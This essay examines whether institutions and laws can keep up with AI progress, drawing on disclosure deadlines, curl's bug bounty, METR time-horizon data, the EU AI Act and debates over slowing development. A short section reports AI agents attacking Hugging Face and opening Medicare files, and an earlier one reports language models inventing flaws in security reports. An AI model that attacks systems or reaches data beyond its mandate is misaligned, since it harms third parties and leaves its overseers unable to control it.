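In November 2026, Project Zero changed its disclosure policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the old timeline "clearly insufficient" and says it is now reasonable to assume no delay between a patch and an attack. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will shorten the patch deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The deadline is therefore still 90 days in December 2026. Anthropic has already moved to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

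A shorter window mainly puts pressure on software makers. Suppose a maker used to take 90 days to write a patch and now takes 30, while its customers still need 87 days to install it. The customers are exposed for 117 days instead of 177, about a third less. But for 87 of those days, attackers can still use the patch to find the flaw. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objects that the new deadlines will exhaust software maintainers, many of them volunteers. The company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025.

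### Curl's bug bounty

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, were early to face security reports that took little effort to produce. From 2019 they paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, says that more than 15% of the reports used to be genuine. In 2025 fewer than 5% were, and many of the rest described plausible flaws that language models had made up. Several members of a team of about seven had to read each report.

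If each report takes three hours of the team's time, the team spends 20 hours for each genuine flaw it finds when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are. The sender may spend only a minute on a report. The bounty had worked because finding something that looked like a flaw took skill and time, which discouraged people who had neither. Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 because they encouraged people to send reports without checking them.

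He does not object to AI itself. In 2025 he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real defects in curl. By the spring of 2026, better AI models had improved the reports, and he described a different problem. Bad reports had become rarer, but good ones were arriving so fast that they took up hours of his day, and the team had no extra time to read them.

### How long organizations took to respond

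Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes those responsible to learn what an AI agent has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. On 18 June, an AI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government wasn't told until 10 September, 84 days later.

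The first delay is the time it took to identify the source of an attack. The second may include time somebody spent deciding whom to tell, so it doesn't show that the access was hard to detect. Still, the length of a delay matters more than its cause to a government that has to respond.

### AI progress and legislation

By one estimate, the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles in slightly more than 84 days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and in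 June Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

Most of the tasks behind these figures involve software and have clear criteria for success, so progress may be slower in work without such criteria. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent results by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring. The series is therefore weak evidence of how fast the strongest models improved during the rest of 2026.

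The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added some during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

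In the 40 months from August 2024 to December 2027, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 1,000-fold if it doubled every four. The difference between these results is a good reason not to plan around either.

A law doesn't have to change as fast as the technology it governs, just as a population can survive with its traits lagging behind the optimum if the environment changes no faster than a critical rate. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies equally to software that can work alone for an hour or for a month. Numbers written into a law go out of date sooner. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but better methods can make a model trained with fewer calculations equally capable. The legislators foresaw this and let the Commission change the threshold without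 a new act.

The amendment that postponed the duties took about eight months from proposal to entry into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Legislators can evidently act fairly quickly when they have to meet a deadline, although in this case they did so to delay the duties.

### Faster institutions, automated defence and built-in delays

One remedy is to make institutions faster. The SEC's response to the flash crash is a reasonable model. The agency introduced a simple measure within weeks, then spent years on trials and corrections. This worked partly because exchanges could reverse the damage by cancelling the worst trades. But faster rulemaking gives people less time to object to a bad rule before it takes effect.

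Automated defenders can work as fast as attackers. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and language models can help write the patches. But automated defence can also fail at machine speed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A company that tests each update first avoids this danger but leaves its systems open to attack for longer.

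Built-in delays work best where someone can impose them on everybody. When an exchange halts trading in a share, no one on that exchange can trade it, but an embargo on news of a software flaw binds only the people who agreed to it. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim arranged a five-day embargo on a flaw in Linux so that its distributors could prepare patches together. The Decoder reports that others had found the same kind of flaw independently and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. A delay can still protect an organization from its own systems, for instance if a bank holds large payments ordered by an AI agent until a person has looked at them.

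### Slowing AI development

The remaining remedy is to slow AI development, the subject of *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

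The benefit of slower progress could be large. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule and the time horizon doubles every four months, the time horizon will have grown 64-fold when the rule is ready. If progress were half as fast, it would have grown 8-fold. But this helps only if the regulator uses the time, and the first two steps would depend on companies that compete with each other. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, so a company can slow down by itself, but governments take much longer than two weeks to act.

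Opponents of a slowdown argue that if only some countries slowed down, others could take the lead, perhaps with less concern for safety, and that a slowdown would postpone benefits such as new medicines. President Trump said in September that the United States would not put on the brakes, and his administration's 2025 AI plan treats the technology as a race that America has to win. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

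A more technical objection is that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump when the pause ended. Institutions could find a jump harder to handle than steady change. This objection is stronger against a short, complete stop than against a slowdown that lasts for years.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions already slow AI down. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and say that adoption takes longest. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to reorganize their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting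 sepsis that did much worse in practice than its developer had claimed, and expect such experience, together with regulation, to make users cautious.

On this view, a fast-rising time horizon is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or court has to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the larger effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to learn. They therefore favor making society more resilient over restricting AI development. They think restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone else less prepared.

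Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where an institution decides for itself whether to use AI, but weaker where outsiders use AI on the institution. Curl's volunteers didn't have to adopt language models to receive thousands of words written by them, and a hospital that never buys an AI system can still have its software attacked by one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. They can, but organizations take 87 days to install patches, which is the kind of slow institutional change that Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts.

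*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow change could be dangerous too. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems could replace people in most of these roles, institutions could do well by their own measures while most people lost income and influence. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often give them less say. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if companies and governments kept replacing people because their rivals did.

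This would be misdirected competence on a large scale, since a state could become better at raising revenue while revenue became a poorer sign that its people were doing well. The oil states only partly support the paper's argument. Some, such as Norway, have stayed democratic, apparently because they had strong institutions before they found oil. The argument also depends on voters failing to change the rules while they still have the influence to do so.

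Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and the consequences of mistakes to keep people in charge of important decisions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken that caution. Project Zero's new policy is a small example of how pressure can remove human judgement without anyone deciding that it was useless. Silvanovich explains that parts of the old policy required negotiating with software makers, for instance over whether a flaw was really fixed, and that the number of flaws was making this unmanageable.
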